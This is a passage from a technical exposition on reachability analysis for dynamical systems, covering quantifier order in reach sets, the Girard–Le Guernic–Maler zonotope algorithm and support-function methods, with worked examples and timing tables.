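The false alarm comes from the order of the quantifiers. With the high initial set, full speed upward brings the initial state (2, −3.5) to the point (5.5, 0) inside the obstacle, and full speed downward brings (2, 3.5) there. For every input, some initial state reaches this point, so the point is in the minimal forward tube. But a controller chooses its input after the initial state is fixed. From (2, −3.5), it can steer down and pass below the low obstacle.

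The running example shows the opposite error. From x = 2, which is doomed, different inputs lead to different next states, so no state is reached under every input. The minimal forward sets are empty after the first step, so they never intersect G.

### The safe region as a complement

A state z is in the safe region S_safe if some input u keeps x(s; z, u) outside G for all s ≥ 0. It is outside S_safe if, for every input u, x(s; z, u) is in G at some s ≥ 0, which is the definition of the minimal backward tube of G without a time limit. S_safe is therefore the complement of this tube. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) defines safe states and the backward tube with the same quantifiers and describes the complement of the tube as the largest safe control invariant set.

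The value function v* of Castellano and colleagues is 1 on this tube and 0 outside it. They call the unsafe regions backward reachable tubes, citing Mitchell. That name is correct as long as it means the minimal backward reachable tube.

With a finite horizon, the complement of the minimal backward tube is too large, because it includes states from which a controller can delay failure but not prevent it. The binary Bellman iteration from b = 0 produces exactly these complements, and each round extends the tube's horizon by one step.

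Even the union of all the finite-horizon tubes misses states from which the controller can delay failure for any finite number of steps but not forever. Under Bertsekas's compactness condition, no such states exist.

A disturbance adds another quantifier, and its position matters too. Wetzlinger and Althoff define their minimal sets by the condition that for every input signal there is a disturbance signal that leads to the target. They have in mind a controller that commits to its input at the start of a time step, while the disturbance acts throughout the step. Over a long horizon, a controller that commits to a whole signal in advance does far worse than one that reacts. Suppose we add a disturbance w with |w| ≤ 0.5 to the running example, so that x⁺ = 2x + u + w. A controller that observes x can use u = −2x and stay in [−0.5, 0.5] forever. If it must fix all its inputs in advance, the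 effect of each disturbance doubles at every later step and the total can reach 0.5, then 1.5, then 3.5, so no state is safe for more than two steps. A doomed region computed this way is too large, so it never leaves out a doomed state, but it may leave no state outside it.

#### One name for opposite sets

The literature does not use these names consistently. Tabbara and colleagues call the doomed states the backward reachable set, although in Mitchell's terms "set" refers to a single time. *ZonoReach* (El-Hajj, van Beers and Solanki, 2025) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which some input leads to a goal, which is the maximal tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses "backward reachable tube" in both senses. If the target is unsafe, the tube contains the states that cannot avoid failure; if the target is a goal, it contains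 the states that can be steered to it.

Wetzlinger and Althoff found that, when there are disturbances, different papers define even "minimal" and "maximal" with different quantifier orders. They therefore put the quantifiers into the names of their sets. For a reader who wants to use a published algorithm, the formula in the definition is a better guide than the name.

### Running time backward

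Many programs compute forward sets, and they can also compute backward sets if the dynamics are reversible. Mitchell proves that the forward sets of a system are the backward sets of its reversed version. For ẋ = Ax + Bu, the reversed system is ẋ = −Ax − Bu. In discrete time, x⁺ = Ax + Bu becomes x = A⁻¹(x⁺ − Bu), which requires A to be invertible.

However, the exchange preserves the quantifiers. A program for maximal forward sets, applied to the reversed system with G as the starting set, computes the maximal backward tube, which contains all the states that could fail. In the running example, one step gives all states with |x| above 1, two steps give every state except 0, and three steps give every state. Removing this tube from K leaves nothing, although the true safe region is [−1, 1]. In general, this subtraction finds the states that stay in K under every input.

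Computing the doomed states requires another way to handle "for every input". Wetzlinger and Althoff note that the minimal backward tube is the intersection of the backward tubes for each input signal. There are infinitely many signals, but intersecting the tubes for only some of them gives an outer approximation, which is what a safety claim requires for the doomed region.

#### Errors that grow backward

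Backward computation can also amplify numerical errors. In a linear system, an error δ in the state becomes e^(At)δ after running forward for time t, and e^(−At)δ after running backward for the same time. If the system is contracting, meaning that neighbouring trajectories approach each other, errors shrink forward in time and grow backward.

Mitchell illustrates this with a toggle circuit, an electronic component whose output has twice the period of its input. An earlier forward analysis proved that such circuits can be chained to form a counter. But the circuit's dynamics contract so strongly that an error in a backward computation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more in a very short time. Mitchell considers it unlikely that a backward analysis would retain any accuracy.

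Switching to a forward algorithm on the reversed system does not help, because the errors still follow the reversed dynamics. Mitchell wrote in the slides for the paper that the results depend on "the desired operator, not the algorithm".

For unstable systems, the forward computation amplifies errors and the backward computation shrinks them. If we start the backward computation in the running example from 3.01 instead of 3, the next bounds are 2.005 and 1.5025 instead of 2 and 1.5, so the error halves at each step. A forward computation would double it. Systems with many state variables often contract in some directions and expand in others, in which case both computations amplify some errors.

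### Forward sets as value functions of a policy

Forward sets correspond to the safety value function of a particular policy. Castellano and colleagues define the t-step reachable set of a policy π from s as the states that π can reach from s in t steps, so v^π(s) is 1 exactly when one of these sets intersects G.

If π may take every action in every state, its t-step reachable set is the maximal forward reach set from s. A forward computation with free inputs therefore gives v^π for a policy that acts completely at random. This policy can produce every trajectory that any other policy can, so no policy has a higher v^π at any state. However, v* is the minimum of v^π over policies.

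In the running example, the states reachable from x = 0 with free inputs form the interval [−1, 1] after one step, [−3, 3] after two and [−7, 7] after three. The half-width after t steps is 2ᵗ − 1. The third interval contains failed states, so v^π(0) = 1 for the random policy. Yet 0 is the safest state, because the system stays there forever if u = 0. The reachable set from any other state also eventually includes failed states, so forward analysis with free inputs certifies no state as safe.

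The result is very different if we choose the controller first. Substituting u = −x into the dynamics gives x⁺ = x. This input is within its limits when |x| ≤ 1, so the forward set from [−1, 1] is [−1, 1] after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Hence v^π = 0 on [−1, 1] for this controller, and since v* ≤ v^π, all these states are in S_safe.

Here the certified interval is the whole safe region, but only because we picked a suitable controller and a suitable starting set. With u = 0, the forward set from [−1, 1] is [−2, 2] after one step and [−4, 4] after two, so the analysis finds a failure. That result is correct for this controller, but it is not evidence that failure is unavoidable from the states in [−1, 1]. A starting set that is slightly too large also spoils the result. If the controller uses u = −x where it can and pushes toward zero with full force elsewhere, the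 largest possible |x| from [−1.2, 1.2] grows to 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and then 4.2, so the forward set meets G at the fourth step. Five sixths of the starting interval is safe under this controller, but we cannot tell which part from the forward set.

| Forward set computed with | Value function it determines | If it never meets G | If it meets G |
|---|---|---|---|
| free inputs | v^π for a policy that may take every action | the starting states are in S_safe, and no input can cause failure | some input from some starting state causes failure |
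| a fixed controller | v^π for that controller | the starting states are in S_safe | that controller fails from some starting state |

Neither kind of forward reachable set determines b*. The value b*(s,a) is 1 only if every later sequence of actions is unsafe, but a forward computation with free inputs shows only that some sequence is unsafe.

Verifying a given controller is still common and useful. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a neural network computes the input and a bounded perturbation acts on the dynamics. Since the network fixes the input and the perturbation can take any allowed value, the system must be safe under every allowed perturbation. Consistent with Mitchell's theorem, they can check either that the forward sets from the initial states avoid the unsafe states, or that the set of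 states that may reach the unsafe set contains no initial state. Either check is enough to prove safety over a fixed number of steps.

Most earlier work on such systems computes reachable sets forward in time, partly because it is difficult to propagate a set backward through a neural network. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions. For the unsafe set, they use the states that may reach it under some perturbation, and for the goal, the states that must reach it under every perturbation. Requiring every perturbation for the unsafe set too would miss initial states that reach it under only some.

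Castellano and colleagues cite the 2006 algorithm of Girard, Le Guernic and Maler for linear systems. Mitchell lists it among the forward methods whose inputs enlarge the set, so in Mitchell's terms it computes a maximal forward set. It therefore answers the safety question for the random policy when applied directly to a controlled system, and for a particular controller when that controller is substituted first. Such a method was still useful because it could handle larger systems. By 2007, researchers had reported forward computations for linear systems with hundreds of state variables, while the grid-based methods that could compute minimal backward tubes had not gone much beyond four.

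## The algorithm of Girard, Le Guernic and Maler

A forward reachability program starts from a set Ω₀ of initial states and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, state the task as computing the first N sets of the sequence

Ωₙ₊₁ = ΦΩₙ ⊕ U.

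The matrix Φ corresponds to A in x⁺ = Ax + Bu, and U now contains the possible values of Bu. In Mitchell's terms, Ωₙ is the maximal forward reach set at step n. Le Guernic and colleagues have in mind problems that typically run for 100 to 1,000 steps and have 2 to 100 state variables. If the linear model is only approximate, a larger U can also cover the modelling error.

### Why the direct computation fails

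If a program applies the recursion directly and stores each set as a list of corners, each Minkowski sum with U usually makes the list longer. In d dimensions, the set after n − 1 steps can have more than (2n)^(d−1)/√d corners. With n = 100, that is over 700 million corners for five state variables and over 10²⁰ for ten.

Zonotopes are far more compact. If Ω₀ and U each have five generators in five dimensions, the set after 99 steps has 500 generators, or 2,500 numbers plus the centre. But the direct recursion multiplies all the generators by Φ at every step, and each step adds the same number of generators, so the total time grows with the square of N, as Althoff and colleagues point out.

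Girard's zonotope method of 2005, the predecessor of the 2006 algorithm, avoids this growth by replacing the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators whenever the list of generators becomes too long. One way to do this is to enclose some of the generators in a box. The running time is then proportional to N, but every replacement adds states that the system cannot reach.

Other methods followed the same scheme, Ωₙ₊₁ = APPROX(ΦΩₙ ⊕ U), where APPROX encloses a set in a simpler one. According to Le Guernic and colleagues, researchers had put most of their effort into finding a good APPROX. Girard and Le Guernic explain in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems using Support Functions* that the states that APPROX adds become starting points for new trajectories, and the next enclosure adds further states around those. This is called the wrapping effect. Le Guernic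 (2009) describes it in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* as an uncontrolled growth of the approximation errors. The error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

For example, if we turn a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both coordinates by 45°, its corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the centre, so the smallest axis-parallel box around it has half-width √2. If we turn that box by 45° and box it again, the half-width becomes 2. Without the boxes, the two turns map the original square onto itself.

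Taking smaller time steps makes the problem worse in this example. Turning a box by an angle θ below 90° and enclosing the result in a new box multiplies the half-width by cos θ + sin θ. A quarter turn therefore doubles the half-width if it is done in two steps of 45°, but multiplies it by about 4.7 if it is done in 90 steps of 1°. Althoff and colleagues warn more generally that increasing N usually no longer reduces the error when the set is simplified at every step.

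Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya developed a more careful approach, which requires an approximation to be tight in a chosen direction ℓ. The exact set then touches the boundary of the approximation in that direction, so both have the same support. Multiplying both sets by Φ preserves the contact but changes its direction to (Φ⁻¹)ᵀℓ. A program can therefore keep one point of contact throughout the computation if each new approximation is tight in the updated direction.

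The approximation can still be poor in other directions, and Le Guernic and colleagues knew of no algorithm of this kind with a bound on the error in terms of diameter, volume or distance. Using many directions does not always help, because they can all converge to the same one. Suppose Φ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The direction (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 2) after one step and (1/32, 32) after five, which is almost vertical. Every other starting direction that is not horizontal also becomes almost vertical, so eventually none of the approximations is reliably accurate in the horizontal direction.

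### Separating sums from linear maps

Le Guernic and colleagues attribute the problem to how the recursion mixes two operations. The Minkowski sum makes the sets more complex, and the recursion then applies the linear map to these more complex sets, which also carries any approximation error into the next step. They therefore separate the two operations.

Since Φ(P ⊕ Q) = ΦP ⊕ ΦQ, we can expand the recursion:

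- Ω₁ = ΦΩ₀ ⊕ U
- Ω₂ = Φ²Ω₀ ⊕ U ⊕ ΦU
- Ω₃ = Φ³Ω₀ ⊕ U ⊕ ΦU ⊕ Φ²U

and in general

Ωₙ = ΦⁿΩ₀ ⊕ U ⊕ ΦU ⊕ … ⊕ Φⁿ⁻¹U.

The term ΦⁿΩ₀ contains the states that the system would reach without any input. Each term ΦⁱU contains the present effects of an input that entered i steps before the latest one. Going from Ωₙ to Ωₙ₊₁ adds only the term ΦⁿU to the sum of input effects. This term is Φ times the one added just before it, and the program does not need to recompute the older terms.

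It therefore keeps three sets. X is the image of the initial set, V is the newest input term, and S is the sum of the input terms so far:

```
X ← Ω₀,  V ← U,  S ← {0}
for n = 1, 2, …, N:
    X ← ΦX
    S ← S ⊕ V
    V ← ΦV
    output Ωₙ = X ⊕ S
```

The program must add V to S before it multiplies V by Φ. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, V has half-widths 1, 2 and 4 in turn. Starting from x = 0, S therefore has half-widths 1, 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, as in the earlier forward computation.

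Suppose Ω₀ and U are zonotopes with about d generators each. Multiplying d generators by a d × d matrix takes d³ multiplications, and the program does this twice per step, once for X and once for V. Forming S ⊕ V only appends generators to a list, so the total time over N steps is O(Nd³).

At the end, the list for S contains Nd generators with d entries each, so storing it takes O(Nd²) memory. The program does not need a separate copy of S for every step, because the list for step n is the beginning of the final list.

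For five state variables and 100 steps, the linear maps take about 25,000 multiplications in total. With corner lists, the last step alone could take more than 10 billion. The algorithm loses no accuracy, because it computes exactly the sets that the original recursion defines.

The method requires Φ to be the same at every step. If Φ changed over time, the program would have to multiply every old input term by the new matrix, and the method would no longer save computation.

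### Starting from continuous time

Le Guernic and colleagues begin with a discrete-time system and do not explain how to obtain one from a differential equation. Le Guernic and Girard later gave a scheme for doing this that also covers the states between sampling instants. For ẋ = Ax + w, where w can vary freely within a set W, and a time step τ, the discrete-time system has the matrix Φ = e^(τA), which moves a state forward by time τ when there is no input.

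The scheme replaces the initial set X₀ with a larger set that contains every state reachable between time 0 and time τ. This larger set is the convex hull of X₀ and an enlarged estimate of the states at time τ. The input set becomes τW plus a ball of radius

β = (e^(τ‖A‖) − 1 − τ‖A‖) · r/‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is a norm of the matrix and r is the largest norm of any point in W. The ball accounts for inputs that change during a step. With these sets, Ωₙ contains every state that the system can occupy between times nτ and (n + 1)τ, so a trajectory cannot slip through a forbidden zone between two samples.

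For the car with acceleration limited to 1, both r and ‖A‖ are 1 if we measure vectors by their largest entry. A time step τ of 0.25 seconds gives β ≈ 0.034, and a step of 0.025 seconds gives β ≈ 0.0003. With the shorter step, the algorithm adds a ball about 100 times smaller, but ten times as often. Le Guernic and Girard prove that the overall error shrinks at least in proportion to τ.

The convex hull of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope, so the zonotope version of the algorithm may have to enclose the starting set in a larger zonotope. It does this at most once, whereas the older methods introduce a new enclosure at every step.

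### Boxes that stay tight

The exact version is fast, but Le Guernic writes that its representation of the sets is sometimes hard to manipulate. With 200 state variables, 100 steps and 200 generators each for Ω₀ and U, the last zonotope has 20,200 generators. Testing whether it intersects a polytope means solving a linear program with one unknown coefficient per generator.

Le Guernic and colleagues therefore also describe a version that outputs boxes. Let BOX(P) be the smallest axis-parallel box that contains P. If P is a zonotope, the half-width of this box in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in that coordinate. The new version still computes X and V exactly, but it changes the other two lines of the loop:

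```
    S ← S ⊕ BOX(V)
    output BOX(X) ⊕ S
```

The output is the smallest possible box around Ωₙ. To prove this, consider two sets P and Q. The largest first coordinate of a sum p + q is the largest first coordinate in P plus the largest in Q. The same is true of the smallest values and of every other coordinate, so

BOX(P) ⊕ BOX(Q) = BOX(P ⊕ Q).

Applying this rule repeatedly shows that the sum of the boxes around U, ΦU, …, Φⁿ⁻¹U is the box around their exact sum. Adding BOX(X) then gives BOX(Ωₙ). Each face of this box touches the exact reachable set.

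The corresponding rule fails for linear maps because BOX(Φ·BOX(P)) can be larger than BOX(ΦP), as in the rotating square example. The algorithm avoids the wrapping effect because it never applies Φ to a box that it introduced as an approximation.

The box version needs much less memory, O(d² + Nd), because X and V take about d² numbers each and each output box takes about 2d. The time remains O(Nd³) because the program still multiplies X and V by Φ at every step.

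#### Eight turns of a square

Let Φ turn the plane by 45°, let Ω₀ be the square [−1, 1]², and let U be the smaller square [−0.1, 0.1]². If a program boxes the whole set at every step, a half-width h becomes √2·h + 0.1 at the next step. The algorithm with three sequences gives very different results:

| Step | Half-width when boxing every step | Half-width with three sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
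| 2 | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 4.72 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 6.78 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 9.69 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 13.80 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 19.62 | 1.97 |

The numbers in the last column go up and down because the exact set's width along the axes changes as it turns. After eight turns, the initial square is back where it started, with half-width 1. Of the eight input terms, four are squares with half-width 0.1 and four are diamonds with half-width 0.141. The total half-width is 1 + 0.4 + 0.566, or about 1.97.

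The exact set at this step is an octagon with an area of 14.8. The tight box has an area of 15.5, whereas the box from the repeated enclosure has an area of about 1,540. After 100 steps, the half-width is about 13 for the tight box and about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the box from the repeated enclosure.

#### Directions other than the axes

A tight box can still contain points near its corners that are outside the exact set. At step 8, the largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 3.93 in the box but 3.37 in the exact set. If failure means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3.5, checking the box gives a false alarm.

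A user can avoid this by adding (1, 1) to the list of directions. The program then also adds up the supports of each V in that direction, as it does the half-widths of the boxes. In the example, the initial square contributes 2, the four small squares contribute 0.8 and the four diamonds contribute 0.57, which gives the exact value of 3.37. Any other direction works in the same way.

Le Guernic and colleagues use this property for hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations. A switch can happen when the state crosses a boundary called a guard. If the guard is a hyperplane and the approximation is tight in both directions perpendicular to it, the approximation intersects the guard exactly when the true reachable set does. The program can therefore check whether a switch is possible without computing the full shape of the reachable set.

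### Running times

Le Guernic and colleagues measured both versions on linear systems of different dimensions, with N = 100 steps:

| State variables | Time, exact | Time, boxes | Memory, exact | Memory, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 s | 0.0 s | 246 KB | 246 KB |
| 10 | 0.02 s | 0.01 s | 492 KB | 246 KB |
| 20 | 0.11 s | 0.07 s | 1.72 MB | 246 KB |
| 50 | 1.11 s | 0.91 s | 8.85 MB | 492 KB |
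| 100 | 8.43 s | 8.08 s | 33.7 MB | 983 KB |
| 150 | 35.9 s | 28.8 s | 75.2 MB | 2.21 MB |
| 200 | 136 s | 131 s | 133 MB | 3.69 MB |

The exact version's memory use quadruples from 100 to 200 variables, as expected from its O(Nd²) memory complexity. At 200 variables, the box version uses about one thirty-sixth as much memory as the exact version but takes almost as long, because both perform the same matrix multiplications.

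Doubling the dimension from 100 to 200 should multiply the time by eight, but it multiplied the measured time by about sixteen in both versions. Girard and Le Guernic later timed the 2006 algorithm again on randomly generated systems, using a 3.2 GHz Pentium IV. Computing tight bounds in d directions took 1.86 seconds for 100 variables and 11.4 seconds for 200, about six times as long. The extra growth in the earlier figures therefore probably came from the program or the computer.

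Their later tests also showed that the 2006 algorithm multiplies whole sets by Φ even when the user wants a bound in only one direction. This took 5.44 seconds with 200 variables and 85.9 seconds with 500. A successor based on support functions avoids most of this work.

Le Guernic and colleagues also compared the box version with the Ellipsoidal Toolbox, which implements the method of Kurzhanskiy and Varaiya, on a system with five state variables over 1,000 steps. The toolbox computed ellipsoids that were tight in one random direction, whereas a five-dimensional box is tight in ten directions, two for each axis. Le Guernic and colleagues report a computing time of 0.01 seconds and conclude that their algorithm is as fast as the ellipsoidal method with two tight directions. One test system is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general, but the proof that the boxes are tight applies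 to every linear system.

### Inner approximations

A box around the reachable set can prove that a system avoids failure, but it cannot prove that failure is possible, because the part of the box that meets G may contain no reachable state. An inner approximation contains only reachable states, so if it meets G, some initial state and some input sequence lead to failure. Le Guernic and colleagues say the algorithm can compute inner approximations that are tight in directions the user chooses.

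The three sequences make it easy to find suitable points. A support vector of P in direction ℓ is a point x of P that maximizes ℓ·x. Adding support vectors of P and Q in the same direction gives a support vector of P ⊕ Q in that direction. A program can therefore find a reachable state on the boundary of Ωₙ by adding support vectors of ΦⁿΩ₀ and of each of the sets U, ΦU, …, Φⁿ⁻¹U, all in the same direction. Repeating this for several directions and taking the convex hull of these points gives an inner approximation that touches the boundary of Ωₙ in each direction. Errors do not build up from step to step, because the program never uses one hull to compute the next.

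In the turning square example, Girard and Le Guernic's formula for zonotopes returns the midpoint of a face whenever several points qualify. At step 8, the four axis directions yield a diamond that covers 52% of the octagon's area. Adding the four diagonal directions raises the coverage to 89%.

This approach takes more computation in high dimensions because covering the whole set requires more and more boundary points. If the exact set is a five-dimensional cube, for example, the convex hull of the midpoints of its ten faces has only 1/120 of its volume. In *Under-Approximate Reachability Analysis for a Class of Linear Systems with Inputs*, Serry and Liu (2021) raise this objection to methods that build the set from boundary points. They instead use the same three sequences as the 2006 algorithm and keep whole zonotopes that lie inside the exact sets.

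A computer generally cannot calculate Φ = e^(τA) exactly, and in any inner approximation of a continuous-time system, a small error in Φ can put part of the computed set outside the true one. Serry and Liu therefore shrink each set before applying the approximate matrix. In one dimension, if the true factor is 2 and the computer uses 2.01, their formula multiplies the interval [−1, 1] by 2/2.01, so its image is the correct interval, [−2, 2]. In higher dimensions, the shrunken set is usually somewhat smaller than necessary, but the error goes to zero in proportion to the time step.

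The shrinking works only if the sets have some thickness in every direction. Serry and Liu therefore assume that the input can directly push the state in every direction. The car does not satisfy this condition, because its input changes the velocity directly but the position only through the velocity. Its set of possible pushes is a line segment in the plane. A small error in Φ may tilt this segment, so that even a shortened version lies outside the true set. Serry and Liu tested their method on systems with between 2 and 200 state variables.

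### From reachable sets to control inputs

Girard, Le Guernic and Maler say their approximations are also useful for control synthesis, which means constructing a controller. Maler describes computing reachable sets as essentially a verification question, in which the controller already exists and the inputs are disturbances, but adds that variants of the method can construct controllers that switch between modes.

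Girard and Le Guernic show that the points a program adds up to find an extreme reachable state, called support vectors, also determine the inputs that lead there. In the turning-square example, suppose the goal is to make x₁ as large as possible after eight steps. If the turn is anticlockwise, the last input should push to the right, for example (0.1, 0). The input before it should be (0.1, −0.1), because the final turn rotates this push so that it points right. A controller that starts from (1, 0) and chooses every input this way reaches x₁ = 1.97, the maximum given by the tight box.

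A controller more often has to reach a target set T. From a state z, the system can reach T in N steps exactly when Φᴺz + s lies in T for some s in Sₙ with n = N. If Φ is invertible, the states that can do this form the set

Φ⁻ᴺ(T ⊕ (−S)),

where S is the sum of input terms after N steps. This is the maximal backward reach set of T, and Serry and Liu give the same formula in continuous time. For every state in an inner approximation of this set, a suitable input sequence exists, and a program can find it by solving an optimisation problem.

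In the running example, a controller can keep the system in the target [−0.5, 0.5] forever. The states that can reach this target in one step are those with |x| ≤ 0.75. For two and three steps the bounds are 0.875 and 0.9375, and with more steps they approach 1, the edge of the safe region. All these states can reach the target without leaving K, so the computation finds almost the entire safe region starting from half of it.

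However, the formula does not constrain the states along the way. In the earlier example, the vehicle moves by x⁺ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and fails in the pit at |x| ≤ 1. For the target [2, 3] and four steps, the formula gives the interval [−2, 7]. This includes −2, from which the vehicle can reach the target in time only by driving through −1, 0 and 1, which are all in the pit. To exclude such routes, a program has to intersect the set with K at every step, which prevents it from separating the sums from the linear maps.

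## Support functions and later tools for forward reachability

To check whether a car can reach a wall, a program needs only the car's largest possible position at each time step. The 2006 algorithm multiplies whole sets by Φ even to compute this one number. Le Guernic and Girard avoid this by following a direction through time instead of a set. Their method also works for any closed, bounded convex sets of initial states and inputs whose support functions a program can evaluate, such as ellipsoids, general polytopes, and sums or convex hulls of these.

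### Following a direction

The reachable sets still obey Ωₙ₊₁ = ΦΩₙ ⊕ U, so the rules for the support of a linear image and of a Minkowski sum give

ρ_Ωₙ₊₁(ℓ) = ρ_Ωₙ(Φᵀℓ) + ρ_U(ℓ).

The support of the new set in direction ℓ depends on the support of the previous set in the direction Φᵀℓ. Applying the rule repeatedly, back to the initial set, gives

ρ_Ωₙ(ℓ) = ρ_Ω₀((Φᵀ)ⁿℓ) + ρ_U(ℓ) + ρ_U(Φᵀℓ) + … + ρ_U((Φᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹ℓ).

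The first term is the initial set's support in a transformed direction. The other terms are plain numbers, and each new step adds one more. The algorithm of Le Guernic and Girard therefore needs to keep only a vector r and a running sum s:

```
1  r ← ℓ
2  s ← 0
3  output ρ_Ω₀(r)
4  for n = 1, 2, …, N:
5      s ← s + ρ_U(r)
6      r ← Φᵀr
7      output ρ_Ω₀(r) + s
```

Line 1 starts with the direction in which the user wants a bound, and line 2 sets the sum of input effects to zero. Line 3 outputs the bound for the initial set. In each round of the loop, line 5 adds the largest effect that one more input can have, line 6 transforms the direction, and line 7 outputs the support of Ωₙ. Line 5 must come before line 6 because the first input term, ρ_U(ℓ), uses the original direction.

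In the earlier example of a turning square, Φ turns the plane by 45° anticlockwise, Ω₀ is [−1, 1]² and U is [−0.1, 0.1]². To bound the first coordinate, we start with r = (1, 0), and Φᵀ turns r clockwise:

| Step n | r | ρ_Ω₀(r) | s | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| 3 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 0.34 | 1.76 |
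| 4 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| 8 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

These are the half-widths of the tight boxes from the 2006 algorithm, but here the program turned one vector at each step instead of a set.

### Cost and speed

Multiplying a d × d matrix by a vector takes d² multiplications. If Ω₀ and U are ellipsoids or zonotopes with about d generators, evaluating their support functions also takes on the order of d² operations. N steps therefore take O(Nd²) operations per direction. For a general polytope in half-space form, each evaluation requires solving a linear program, which takes longer.

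Computing r and s for one direction doesn't require their values for any other direction, so the directions can be divided among processors that don't need to exchange data.

Le Guernic and Girard also found a way to share work between directions. If a second direction is (Φᵀ)ᵖℓ, the program already reaches it while following ℓ. The support in that direction at step n is ρ_Ω₀(rₙ₊ₚ) + sₙ₊ₚ − sₚ, where the subscripts on r and s are step numbers. In the turning-square example, one run of 15 steps covers all eight axis and diagonal directions for eight steps, which would otherwise take eight runs. The directions must be chosen with care because (Φᵀ)ᵖℓ often settles toward one line as p grows. Girard and Le Guernic also note that the shared version no longer runs in parallel.

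If Φᵀℓ = λℓ with λ ≥ 0, the bound after n steps is λⁿρ_Ω₀(ℓ) + (1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹)ρ_U(ℓ), so the whole computation needs only two support evaluations. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, λ is 2, and starting from 0 gives a bound of 2ⁿ − 1, the half-width found earlier.

Le Guernic and Girard compared the new method with the 2006 algorithm on random systems with zonotopes, over 100 steps:

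| State variables | Directions | 2006 algorithm | Support functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5.44 s | 0.05 s |
| 500 | 1 | 85.9 s | 0.28 s |
| 200 | 200 | 11.4 s | 11.1 s |
| 50 | 2,500 | 7.38 s | 9.83 s |

The advantage is large for one direction and disappears when the number of directions reaches the number of variables. Many safety questions need only a few directions. In one test, on an electrical transmission line with 81 state variables, the only quantity of interest was the voltage at the receiving end after the input voltage switched. Computing bounds on that voltage over three nanoseconds took 0.10 seconds.

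Althoff and Frehse, in *Combining Zonotopes and Support Functions for Efficient Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, note that approximating the whole shape of an n-dimensional reachable set to within a distance ε requires on the order of 1/εⁿ⁻¹ directions. Even modest accuracy is therefore infeasible in high dimensions.

### The states between two samples

As described earlier, Le Guernic and Girard cover the states between sampling instants by enlarging the initial set X₀. For ẋ = Ax + w, with w in W, time step τ and the unit ball B of the chosen norm, the enlarged set is

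Ω₀ = hull(X₀, e^(τA)X₀ ⊕ τW ⊕ αB),

where hull is the convex hull of two sets and

α = (e^(τ‖A‖) − 1 − τ‖A‖) · (R_X + R_W/‖A‖).

Here R_X and R_W are the largest norms of points in X₀ and W.

The hull contains the line segment from each starting state x to each approximate end state e^(τA)x + τw. Real trajectories curve, and the input may change along the way. The proof shows that at time t a trajectory is at most (t/τ)α away from the corresponding point on such a segment. This bound grows from zero at the start to α at the end, so it is enough to enlarge the end set by α before taking the hull.

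The smaller radius β given earlier is enough for the later intervals, because Ω₀ already accounts for the curvature due to the initial states.

The theorem on accuracy measures the Hausdorff distance between Ωₙ and the exact set for the same interval, which is the farthest that any point of one set is from the other set. This distance is at most

τ · e^(T‖A‖) · (‖A‖D/4 + τ‖A‖²R_X + e^(τ‖A‖)R_W),

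where T is the time horizon and D is the diameter of X₀. Since the whole expression contains the factor τ, the bound shrinks at least in proportion to the time step.

Suppose the car from the first section starts at rest at position 0 and can accelerate freely, by at most 1 m/s², for two seconds. It can travel exactly 2 metres. The algorithm, with vectors measured by their largest entry, gives these results:

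| Time step | Steps | Computed largest position | Excess | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 8 | 2.26 m | 0.26 m | 2.37 |
| 0.125 s | 16 | 2.13 m | 0.13 m | 1.05 |
| 0.0625 s | 32 | 2.06 m | 0.06 m | 0.49 |

If the wall is 2.1 metres away, the method proves that the car cannot hit it only with the smallest of these time steps. The excess halves with the time step, consistent with the theorem, but is much smaller than the theorem's bound, which has to hold for every matrix with the same norm, including those whose errors grow exponentially. For a horizon of 20 seconds, the factor e^(T‖A‖) alone is about 485 million, so the theorem is more useful for proving that the method converges than for estimating its error.

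The radius α also depends on where we put the origin. If we measure the car's position from a point 100 metres behind it, R_X rises from 0 to 100. With a time step of 0.25 seconds, the computed travel distance then rises from 2.26 to 11.6 metres, although the car is the same.

In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions*, Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) describe such norm-based methods as fast but the least accurate. They use a tighter alternative that encloses the curvature with an interval matrix, whose entries are ranges of numbers. The most accurate method they list works from both ends of the time step, but it solves one quadratic optimisation problem per state variable at every step.

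Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use a simpler version that works from one end and needs no optimisation. It computes the enlargement for the initial states from A²X₀ instead of the norm of X₀. For the car, A² is zero because without an input its state moves in a straight line, so their formulas give exactly 2 metres for every time step in the table and every choice of origin.

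### Why the direction should stay fixed

Varaiya had already used support functions for reachability in 1998, in a scheme that needs less computation. The scheme replaces ℓ by (Φᵀ)⁻¹ℓ at every step, so the support of Ωₙ₊₁ in the new direction is the support of Ωₙ in the old direction plus one input term. Each step can therefore reuse the last result, but the directions change with the dynamics.

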